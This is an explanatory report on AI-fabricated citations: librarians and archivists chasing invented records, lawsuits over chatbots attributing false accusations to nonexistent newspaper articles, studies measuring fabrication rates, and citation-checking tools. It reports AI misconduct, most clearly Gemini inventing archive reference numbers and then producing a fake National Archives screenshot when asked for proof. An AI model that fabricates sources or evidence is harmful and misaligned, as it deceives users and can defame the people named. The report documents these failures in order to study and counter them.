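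Archives hold unpublished material, such as letters, photographs and official files, often in a single copy. No other library's catalogue will list a letter that exists only in one archive, and the archive's own catalogue may not list it either. Hindi (2026) explains in *As AI changes archivists' work, U-M is helping guide the future* that archivists often describe a collection by box or folder, not item by item, and have digitised only a small part of what they hold. A catalogue entry might list ten years of correspondence without showing whether a particular letter or telegram is included, so someone has to open the box to find out.

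Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose half the items people ask for are real. If a catalogue lists 98% of real books, a failed search leaves about a 2% chance that the book exists. If an archive's catalogue lists only 10% of its individual letters, a failed search leaves a 47% chance that the letter exists, barely below the 50% chance before the search. Falls makes the same point from experience: "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist."

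A false catalogue number is easier to expose if the archive has catalogued its records one by one. *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*, in Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, describes how Lyn James, a family historian, used Google's Gemini to look for the will of Francis Beaton, of Dorset. She had already used the online catalogue of the UK's National Archives to find Richard Beaton's will, which mentioned a son called Francis. Gemini gave her four reference numbers in the right series of records, but when she looked them up, each belonged to another man's will. PROB 11/221/421, for instance, was the will of Lazarus Swett.

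James then asked Gemini for an image of its search result. It produced a fake screenshot of the National Archives website, with the wrong logo, a misspelling of "Archives" and another false number. When she questioned the image, Gemini's reply was that it had no connection to the catalogue and had guessed the numbers, and that the series contained no will for Francis. This last claim was no more reliable than the earlier answers, because Gemini had not searched the series this time either. James could rule out the numbers she had been given, but they did not help her determine whether Francis Beaton had left a will somewhere else.

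### Questions, time limits and guides

The simplest response is to ask where a reference came from. Futurism quotes a librarian who searched for three of a student's citations without success, then asked about the list and learned that it came from Google's AI. Asking at the start would have avoided most of that work. The Library of Virginia planned to have researchers check their own sources first and disclose any that came from AI.

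Patrons can disclose that a citation came from an AI system only if they know it did. Someone who had read the Sun-Times list would have named a newspaper as the source, and Waite's psychologist could have named a scientific journal. It might be better to ask whether the patron has seen the work itself or only a reference to it, since that also catches invented citations that other publications have repeated.

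Falls also expected her library to limit how long staff spend verifying information. A limit leaves time for other patrons' requests, but it will sometimes end the search for a real but poorly described document. The risk is greatest in archives, where a real record may take the longest to find. If staff stop early, they should tell the patron that they haven't found the record, not that it doesn't exist.

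Several archives have published guides. The ICRC directs researchers to its online catalogue and to scholarly works that cite its records accurately. Hagley, a museum and library in Delaware, lists four databases in which to check anything a chatbot suggests. In *AI for Archival Research?* (McQuirter, 2026), Hagley's reference archivist also sees a benefit, because chatbots bring its collections to the attention of researchers who had overlooked them. Some of the items chatbots suggest are real but unavailable because staff haven't yet processed them.

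In their teaching, librarians used to recommend Google Scholar over an ordinary web search, but Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, wants them to explain that some of its entries come only from other papers' reference lists. On some journal platforms, a link beside each reference opens a page in the reader's own library system that looks like a catalogue record and offers to order a copy. The library software builds this page from the reference, so an invented paper gets one too, and a student could reasonably take it as confirmation that the paper exists.

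### Whether the requests are increasing

No library seems to have published a count of these requests over time, so the evidence for a trend in 2026 is mostly librarians' observations. In January, Michigan librarians told WKAR that requests were increasing. Ojala had expected them to fall as the problem became better known, but wrote in the spring that they "keep coming". In May, McQuirter reported a "sharp increase" at Hagley in reference questions written with AI, though he did not say how many were about items that do not exist.

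Tay, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that invented references no longer seemed a serious issue at his university in Singapore, though he saw librarians elsewhere still complaining about them. He credits tools that search before answering, especially those that search a scholarly database instead of the open web. Both accounts could be right, because students with access to such tools may ask librarians for fewer nonexistent works while family historians and newspaper readers ask for more.

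Researchers have begun to study these requests, but on a small scale. *Call for Participation* (Edwards, 2025) relays an invitation from Dana Laird of SUNY Brockport to a survey of academic library workers who handle article requests. The survey's deadline was September 2025, and no results appear to be public. *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, by Jinio and Lastimosa, draws on 19 Reddit comments from April 2026. The most recent publication, *Archivists in the Loop* (Courtney, Farrell and Johnston, 2026), summarises what thirty archivists, scholars and technologists discussed at a symposium in June. A library could learn more by recording, for a few months each year, how many requests its staff fail to trace and where patrons found the references.

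## Lawsuits by people accused and publishers named in invented articles

When a chatbot cites a nonexistent newspaper article to support an accusation, it can harm both the person accused and the newspaper. In the United States, the person can sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. The newspaper can sue under trademark law, which bars businesses from misleading customers about who made a product. Judges have let several claims of both kinds go ahead, but this means only that the allegations, if true, would support a case.

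### The accusation against Jonathan Turley

In spring 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples, "together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles". One example concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. According to the answer, a former student had accused him of trying to touch her on a trip to Alaska run by Georgetown's law school. The answer quoted a Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018.

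In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) writes that he has never taught at Georgetown, taken students on a trip or faced such an accusation. The Post looked for the article and didn't find it. According to its report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, two of the other four examples also appeared to be false, and the false answers also cited nonexistent articles from the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times. The Post had mentioned Turley that month, but in a story about the lawyer Michael Avenatti, a former student of his.

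An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company tries to be transparent with new users about ChatGPT's errors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory Accusations*. Turley did not sue. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024), he writes that OpenAI never contacted him and that ChatGPT had begun returning an error when people asked about him by name. It did the same for several other people, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had taken legal action over a false story. Turley thinks OpenAI blocked the names to stop the false stories. If so, the block also kept ChatGPT from giving true information about him.

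### What a defamation claim has to prove

A lawsuit by Turley would have been difficult because the only person known to have received the original answer was Volokh, who checked it. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation in Delaware: the statement is defamatory, the defendant published it to a third party, it refers to the person suing, the third party understood that it was defamatory, and it caused injury. A statement to one other person is enough to count as published, so a private chatbot answer can qualify.

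The person suing must also prove fault. A private individual often has to prove only negligence. A public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the public figure must prove that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

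Mark Walters, a radio host, failed on several of these points in Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia case. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary included an accusation that Walters had embezzled from the group, which was not in the suit. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open Riehl's link to the suit, and gave the false summary only after further questions. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the summary was wrong, and he never published it.

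In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, Walters had not shown even negligence, and he had not shown damages. To show fault, Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate, but Cason wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

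### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist in Tennessee, has tried to supply that kind of evidence. He sued Google in Delaware for $15 million on 22 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of them is true.

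Starbuck also alleges that the tools made up their sources. According to Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed*, he says Google's AI credited nonexistent articles to Rolling Stone, Newsweek, the New York Post, Salon, the Daily Beast and Mediaite itself.

He says he warned Google repeatedly. In December 2023 he complained on the social network X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him until February 2024, when she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The earliest statement in the complaint dates from two days after the second letter.

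PPC Land reported that Google publicly said most of Starbuck's claims concerned Bard's hallucinations, which the company said it had dealt with in 2023. That doesn't match the complaint, in which all 22 statements at issue date from 2025. Claims Journal (2026) also reported that Google could be liable for Bard's answers, but Starbuck uses those only as evidence that Google knew about the problem.

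On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations and asks whether the plaintiff could possibly win, while federal courts require a claim to be plausible. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer describe the Delaware rules as unusually permissive.

To show that the statements had reached other people, as defamation law requires, Starbuck described two strangers who had approached him. A woman asked whether women had really accused him, because her mothers' group had seen a biography generated by Google's AI. A man believed Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Adams held that Starbuck did not yet have to name them. She also accepted an allegation that Google's AI had "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was treating its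 AI as unreliable except when it gave this figure. Adams replied that the figure was at least possible, which was all the rules required.

The figure is poor evidence for a trial unless the model had access to Google's records, because a model asked for a total can generate one as easily as it generates a page number. Volokh (2025), in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, calls the complaint's many AI "admissions" red herrings. One is Gemini's supposed admission that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage political opponents. Adams called that theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Calvert (2026) discusses the same theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

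The letters are more promising as evidence of actual malice. Volokh thinks a court might find it if Google kept publishing the statements after its executives and lawyers knew they were false. Adams has not seen the letters, so it's unclear which statements they identified. Google could not use a warning about one false accusation to predict what its AI would invent next, but some accusations recurred, and the claim about the Capitol riot appears four times in the complaint's list.

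Adams also noted that fabricating sources can support a finding of actual malice. That reasoning makes sense for a human writer, who knows when a source is made up, but no Google employee is alleged to have written the fake citations. To use them as evidence of malice, Starbuck would probably need to show that the people responsible for the AI knew it was inventing sources about him and did nothing.

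Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI answer can be defamatory, so it can still dispute that later. It did not rely on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. Volokh and Bambauer argue that this law does not protect AI-generated text. The July ruling, the latest in the case, allows the suit to move to discovery, but Adams has not found that Google defamed anyone. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over different false statements, and they settled.

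### Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma

On 29 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised Starbuck's case at a Senate hearing. She said that Gemma, Google's family of models for developers, had falsely claimed both that he had been accused of child rape and that she had defended him. The next day she wrote to Google's chief executive about a false accusation against herself.

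According to the letter (Blackburn, 2025), someone asked Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma answered that a state trooper had claimed that Blackburn pressured him to obtain prescription drugs during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote that there was no such accusation or trooper, and that the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma also gave links to news articles as support, but they led to error pages and unrelated stories.

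Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, according to Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. Castro agrees in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* that the accusation was false but stresses that it did not come from Gemini, the model Google offers to the public.

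In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn objected that developers still had copies of Gemma, which Google could not control. She also reported that Gemini had not invented an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google's design choices had caused the harm. Her comparison suggests that Google could have prevented this answer, but does not show that it could prevent every false accusation. Her charge of bias against conservatives is harder to assess because her letter includes no comparison of how often Gemma invents accusations against conservatives and liberals.

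Blackburn complained as a senator and does not appear to have sued. If she sued, she would have to prove actual malice and show who received the answer, whom she did not name in her letter.

### Whether a warning defeats the claim

In Walters, warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong helped OpenAI win, but Judge Cason did not rely on them alone. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give false answers, and the lawsuit he asked about was filed after the model's training data ended. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's conclusion that "a reasonable user like Riehl" would have tried to verify the summary before believing it. A first-time user with no reason to doubt the summary might have believed it without checking.

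Google also cited its warnings in the Starbuck case, but Adams declined to consider them at that stage. Nobody had shown her the warnings' wording or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

A federal court in Chicago is hearing a similar dispute about AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. James Keene, an author and television producer, alleges that in May 2025 a summary stated that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued that, given its warnings, ordinary users would not believe the summaries conveyed facts. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's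 *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

A Munich court went further under German law, ordering Google to stop spreading false claims from AI Overviews that connected publishing companies with fraud. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* dates the order to 28 May 2026. The court held Google directly responsible and found that a warning to check the answer was insufficient, according to ASIS International. Google said it would appeal.

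An invented newspaper citation weakens the argument that warnings keep reasonable readers from believing false answers. Most warnings advise users to check important information, and an answer that quotes a named newspaper on a specific date appears to have been partly checked already. The citation also gives a cautious reader something to look up, as Volokh did. Whether a reasonable reader would have believed the answer may therefore depend on how easily they could have discovered that the article didn't exist.

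### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

Newspapers credited with invented articles have a different complaint, since the false text usually isn't about them. In February 2025 fourteen news publishers, including those of The Guardian and The Atlantic, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in federal court in New York. Both publications had earlier dealt with ChatGPT's inventions.

In part of their complaint, they allege that when a user asks Cohere's language model, Command, for a particular article with its retrieval feature off, it "will often hallucinate an answer, completely manufacturing the text of the requested article". The publisher's name appears with the result. If the requested article is real, a user who checked only the headline and date would find nothing wrong.

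The publishers sued over this under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark law. They claim infringement of registered trademarks and false designation of origin, which means misleading people about where a product comes from. For both claims, the publishers must own a valid trademark, Cohere must have used it in commerce without permission, and the use must be likely to confuse consumers about who made or approved the product. Cohere did not dispute that the trademarks were valid, but it raised three defences.

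Cohere first argued that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, because customers pay for access to Command, not for a particular answer, and only the user who asked sees each answer. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument on 13 November 2025 in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025). The complaint alleged that the names appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers, and that false articles could draw readers and subscriptions away from the publishers. Cohere had also argued that it did not use the names to pass off its products as the publishers' work. McMahon replied that the publishers were alleging that it did, and called this "a classic passing-off claim".

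Cohere's second defence was that the publishers had not identified any customer who was actually confused. McMahon ruled that they did not have to at this stage. Courts in New York usually weigh eight factors to decide whether two similar trademarks are likely to cause confusion, but they can skip that analysis when the names are identical. McMahon also found confusion plausible because publishers have announced licensing deals with other AI companies, and a reader who knows about those deals might assume that Cohere has one too.

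The third defence, nominative fair use, lets a business use another company's trademark to refer to that company's product, as a garage does when it advertises repairs to a particular make of car. Cohere said that it had used the names only to identify what the user had asked for. That reasonably describes an answer that accurately summarises a real Guardian article, but not one that invents an article, because then there is no Guardian product to refer to. The publishers answered that, by Cohere's logic, any company could put Chanel's name on handbags that Chanel had not made. McMahon agreed with the publishers and doubted that the defence applied, but did not make a final decision.

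Cohere also argued that trademark law should not cover "communicative products" such as text. It relied on Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox, a 2003 Supreme Court decision about a company that had sold another's work under its own name. McMahon held that Dastar did not prevent claims over the opposite practice of putting someone else's name on one's own work.

Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* (2025) calls the trademark ruling the most novel part of the decision. The court did not find that Command misled anyone. The publishers' examples came from their own investigators, and at trial the publishers would need stronger evidence of how ordinary customers react. As of May 2026, Law360's *Advance Local Media LLC et al v. Cohere Inc* (2025) listed nothing after the November ruling.

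### Dilution and the claims against OpenAI and Perplexity

The New York Times used a different trademark claim, dilution, when it sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. Its complaint describes a GPT model that cited a January 2020 Times article about a possible link between orange juice and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The Times says it never published such an article.

Dilution law protects a famous trademark from uses that make it less distinctive or harm its reputation. The Times argues that its name loses value when it appears on inaccurate text. The Times does not have to prove that readers are likely to be confused, which would help if OpenAI argued that its warnings prevent confusion. But it must show that the American public widely recognises its trademark, which is easier for the Times than for a local paper. In April 2025, though, the judge also let dilution claims by the New York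 Daily News and several regional newspapers go ahead.

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024 for false designation of origin and dilution. They allege that its search tool credits their papers with text they did not publish. The trademark claim against Cohere concerns answers written without retrieval, but Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so it might be able to point to a real article behind an answer. The dispute would then be about which sentences came from that article. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but that ruling was about where the case belonged and did not address the trademark claims.

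### What these laws leave out

| Claim | What it protects | What the claimant must show | Who would struggle to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Reputation | A false and damaging statement that reached someone else, with fault | A scholar credited with a harmless article |
| Infringement or false designation of origin | Names that tell customers who made a product | Use in commerce that is likely to confuse customers | A judge credited with an invented opinion |
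| Dilution | Famous trademarks | Use likely to weaken the trademark or harm its reputation | A small journal or local newspaper |

The White House health report credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a nonexistent paper on a subject she had studied. She would have trouble showing that the citation was defamatory, because a plausible paper in her own field would not make colleagues think less of her. She could object that it misrepresented her work, but American defamation law doesn't give people a general right to an accurate list of publications. Trademark law would help her little more, because few scholars use their names as brands to sell anything. Popular novelists do, so Isabel Allende would have a better trademark argument over the invented book that the Chicago Sun-Times credited to her.

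The opinion that ChatGPT credited to Judge Adalberto Jordan in Mata v. Avianca was incoherent and might have embarrassed him. To win a defamation suit, he would have to prove actual malice, because he is a public official, and he would need a reader who believed he had written the opinion. He also sells nothing that customers might confuse with the fake, which would weaken a trademark claim. Judge Castel could make the lawyers write to Jordan only because they were already in his court and he had the power to punish them.

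Someone who spends hours looking for an invented work has no claim under defamation or trademark law. When a chatbot makes up a catalogue number for the Red Cross archives, the false reference doesn't defame the Red Cross and probably doesn't confuse customers, but archive staff still have to answer the researcher who asks for the document.

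## How often models invent sources in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers choose the models and the prompts, then look up the references. They therefore know which model invented a source and what it was asked, which outsiders usually cannot tell from court cases and published papers. These tests show that the newest models invent far fewer references than ChatGPT did in 2023. However, cheaper models still invent many, and so do stronger ones when they answer questions about obscure work without searching the web.

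### The first measurements

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many fields, then tried to find all 636 works it cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, as Naser (2026) recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*.

Naser also describes a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o about mental disorders that are more and less familiar to the public. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Its rate was well below GPT-4's 18% for depression and well above it for the less familiar conditions, so a single rate for a model means little unless readers know which topics were tested.

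### Ten cheaper models from memory

Naser's own test covered ten small and mid-range models without web search. He asked them for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and repeated each prompt three times. Software looked up 69,557 references in three databases and scored each one out of 100 on how well it matched the closest record. The title counted for 60 points, and the authors and year for 20 each. A reference needed 80 points to count as real.

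By that standard, the share that failed ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of the failures were corrupted citations, however. When Naser had another model search the web for a sample of references that had scored 65 to 79, it found that 71 of 75 were real. Lowering the pass mark to 65 therefore gives a better estimate of how many references were fabricated:

| Model | Failed with a pass mark of 80 | Failed with a pass mark of 65 |
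|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |

GPT-5-mini did better than the smaller GPT-5-nano, and Maverick did better than the smaller Scout. Results for newer models were mixed. GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini, perhaps partly because it gave fewer than half as many references, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor. Naser suggests several possible reasons for Haiku's decline but has no data to choose between them.

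The wording of the request affected every model's failure rate. With the stricter pass mark, 55.0% of references failed when Naser asked for the most influential papers on a topic, and 74.1% failed when he asked for recent advances. Both figures are above the overall average of 42%, presumably because that average includes prompts where the models only had to choose papers from a list he supplied. If so, the rates in the table understate how often references written purely from memory fail.

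Qian (2026) found a similar effect when four models had to supply references for 144 claims without searching. Requiring works from a particular range of years was among the conditions that most reduced the share of real references, though the models still produced neatly formatted entries. Overall, no more than 47.5% of any model's references were real. In a larger test, *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

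Naser concludes that prompts induce fabrication, because the models gave no references in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any. But those prompts told the models not to cite papers, so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. Naboulsi's experiment is better evidence on this point, because his post-trained models often gave fabricated or unsupported citations even when he had not asked for any.

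### Stronger models with and without search

Naser left out the most capable models, but Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *HalluHard*. They held three-turn conversations with each model about law, medicine, research and programming. For programming, they checked the code itself. For the other subjects, they told the model to cite sources for its claims, and a second model extracted individual claims, found the cited works and read the text where it could. The second model agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

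They report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions:

| Model | Claims with a false or wrong reference | Claims the source did not support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the reference failures. Unsupported claims fell less, and with search they outnumbered reference failures by about four to one for Claude and eight to one for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

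These rates are not comparable with Naser's because they count claims instead of references, include corrupted citations, and come from deliberately difficult questions, half of them based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Errors could also repeat, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

In a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about papers and artworks, some real but obscure and others invented by the researchers. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented. The researchers suggest that an obscure real work appears in training data just enough to prompt a guess, but too little for the model to get the details right. A user who tests a chatbot with an obviously fake title may therefore trust the chatbot too much.

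### Links from search tools and research agents

A link can fail even when the article exists, so audits of links measure something slightly different. In their April 2026 audit, Rao and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to separate invented links from ones that no longer worked. They found that 10.7% of links from two deep research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% from eight chatbots with search.

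The agents' rates differed widely. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than that of most ordinary chatbots. Google's agent also produced 113 links per question, compared with 41 for OpenAI's, so a typical report from Google's agent contained about 15 invented links and one from OpenAI's contained one or two.

Rao and colleagues also checked 168,021 links that three newer models gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8% of the links were dead, including both invented links and out-of-date ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of dead links was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

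Gaps in the archive can make the measured rates of invention too high, but the audit also leaves out links to sites that block automated visitors, and some of those links may be false. The systems in the comparison of agents and chatbots are also old by late 2026.

### The Stanford study

On 2 November 2026, the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) reported in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that they had repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings was Walters and Wilder's. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, "though some models still do".

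*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* fitted a trend to each effect by the models' release dates and compared the trend's level on 30 September 2026 with the original result. It called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Fabricated citations were among the 22 findings that expired. Because GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations, this finding would count as expired even at a rate of 11%, and individual models could still be well above the trend. The best models seem to be far below 11%. In a blog post with the same title, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the current frontier is "at or approaching zero".

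Queen and Zou classed two related faults, false answers in niche subjects and invented software package names, as weakened rather than expired. Walters and Wilder's 42 topics covered many fields, so newer models may do well on them but still have trouble with a narrow question. Search could also explain part of the improvement, since Fan and colleagues found that it makes a large difference. Retraction Watch wrote in the headline of its 28 November *Weekend reads* (2026) that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That fairly describes the best models on broad topics, but not yet every model people use.

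### Why high guessing rates don't contradict it

The testing firm Artificial Analysis published figures in autumn 2026 that seem to point the other way. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

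These are not shares of all answers. The firm counts only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets three wrong and declines two. Its rate is 60%, because it gave false answers to three of the five questions it didn't get right. Another model answers 50 correctly, gets two wrong and declines 48, so its rate is 4%. The first model's rate is fifteen times as high, though it gave only one more false answer.

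Artificial Analysis also tests models on facts rather than references. It measures only what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, while Queen and Zou's result also depends on how often a model lacks a suitable reference. A model could therefore invent almost no references on familiar topics and still be quite likely to invent one when it doesn't know of a suitable source.

### Why cases rose while models improved

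Documented cases kept increasing as the tests improved. By mid-October, Charlotin's database listed 74% more cases involving US lawyers for 2026 than for all of 2025. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined several tracking efforts and found steady growth in cases among both lawyers and people representing themselves. Topaz's team found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers rose more than tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

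A lower rate of invention does not have to mean fewer cases, because the number of documented cases is a product of several things:

documented cases = references requested from AI × share invented × share that users fail to catch × share that someone later finds and records

If the share of references that were invented fell by two-thirds while requests tripled, the number of invented references would stay the same. Greater use of AI is certainly part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in the arXiv subfields where authors relied more on AI to write. But growth in the number of users alone is unlikely to explain the legal figures. The share of summer associates using AI at work grew by only a fifth between 2025 and 2026 in the survey Hicks cites, while cases involving US lawyers were on pace to more than double. Lawyers may also have used AI for more of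 their work, which such a survey wouldn't measure. Most of the lawyers who were caught worked in small practices, where AI use may have grown at a different rate.

Better detection could explain some of the rise in court cases involving invented citations, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and Charlotin only began counting in 2025. But a new habit of checking references could not have produced the rise in invented citations in research papers, because both large audits applied the same method to papers from every year.

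Timing explains more. In February 2026, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) described GPT-5.2 as ChatGPT's current model. GPT-6.1-Sol, which did so well in the Stanford study, must have come out between then and September. Topaz's data end in February, so every paper in that audit appeared before GPT-6.1-Sol could have helped write it. Because papers are published some time after they are written, authors used even older models. The fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts during 2026 also fits this account. He credits the fall mostly to better models and tools, though late additions to the counts may shrink it.

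Studies of models also lag behind the models themselves, which makes today's models look worse than they are. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online, and in 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper that drew general conclusions about AI from GPT-4o. A reader who finds a high fabrication rate in a new journal article should check which model was tested.

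Free and older models probably account for some of the remaining cases. Naser found that small, cheap models invent references much more often than the best ones, and not everyone switches to a new model when it appears. Even a model that can search may answer from memory, as GPT-5.3-chat usually did in the study by Amani and colleagues. It is hard to say how many cases this explains, because most of the database entries for US lawyers do not include the tool's name.

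People also ask harder questions than most tests include. In Mata v. Avianca, Schwartz wanted precedents for a legal argument that Castel later rejected, so there were few or no real cases for ChatGPT to cite. Linardon's tests on obscure disorders and Qian's tests with restricted years show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Such requests can't explain the rise unless they have become more common, but they explain why a model that does well on 42 broad topics can still mislead a lawyer or a specialist.

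Even a low rate of invention matters in a long reference list. If each reference independently has a 1% chance of being invented, a list of 30 has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.99³⁰). A single fake among 29 real works is also harder to notice than GPT-3.5's many inventions were, and even Topaz missed one in his own commentary.

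## Tools that check whether a cited source exists

Someone who wants to find one fake among thirty references has to look up all thirty. A reference checker automates most of this searching. The best checkers catch nearly all invented works, but they also flag some real ones. Because real references vastly outnumber invented ones, most flags can be false alarms.

### From a reference list to a verdict

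*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical checker. It splits a reference into fields such as title, authors, year and identifier. It then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and keeps the record with the closest title. If no record is close enough, it can search the web. A language model then compares the reference with the record and scores the match from 0 to 10. Fixed cut-offs turn the score into a verdict of exact match, corrupted citation or fabricated citation. The model compares two texts instead of answering from memory, unlike ChatGPT when Steven Schwartz asked it whether Varghese was a real case. In a test on physics references, some of which the researchers had altered or replaced with invented ones, the checker classified 88.9% correctly. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents an open-source tool that searches the same three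 databases.

To check the citations in a PDF, software first has to find the reference list and separate the entries, and it can make errors at this step. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that GROBID, a program for this task, often stopped at a page break and sometimes extracted only about 10 of a paper's 50 references. The checker then doesn't search for the other 40, so it can't flag any that are invented.

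Splitting an entry into fields is also unreliable, and a misread title can make a real work look invented. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, compared ways of splitting entries for their checker, CiteTracer. Fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, and a language model that reread the text raised this to 98.2%. Accuracy for titles reached 98.5% only when the model also had an image of the printed entry.

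The fastest way to look up a reference is by an identifier such as a DOI, but the identifier can belong to a different paper. The fabricated references in Topaz's audit of medical papers had the identifiers of unrelated real papers, so a checker that tested only whether an identifier worked would have passed them all. Khajavi and colleagues' checker sends a reference to a second model if the link in the reference leads to a paper with a very different title.

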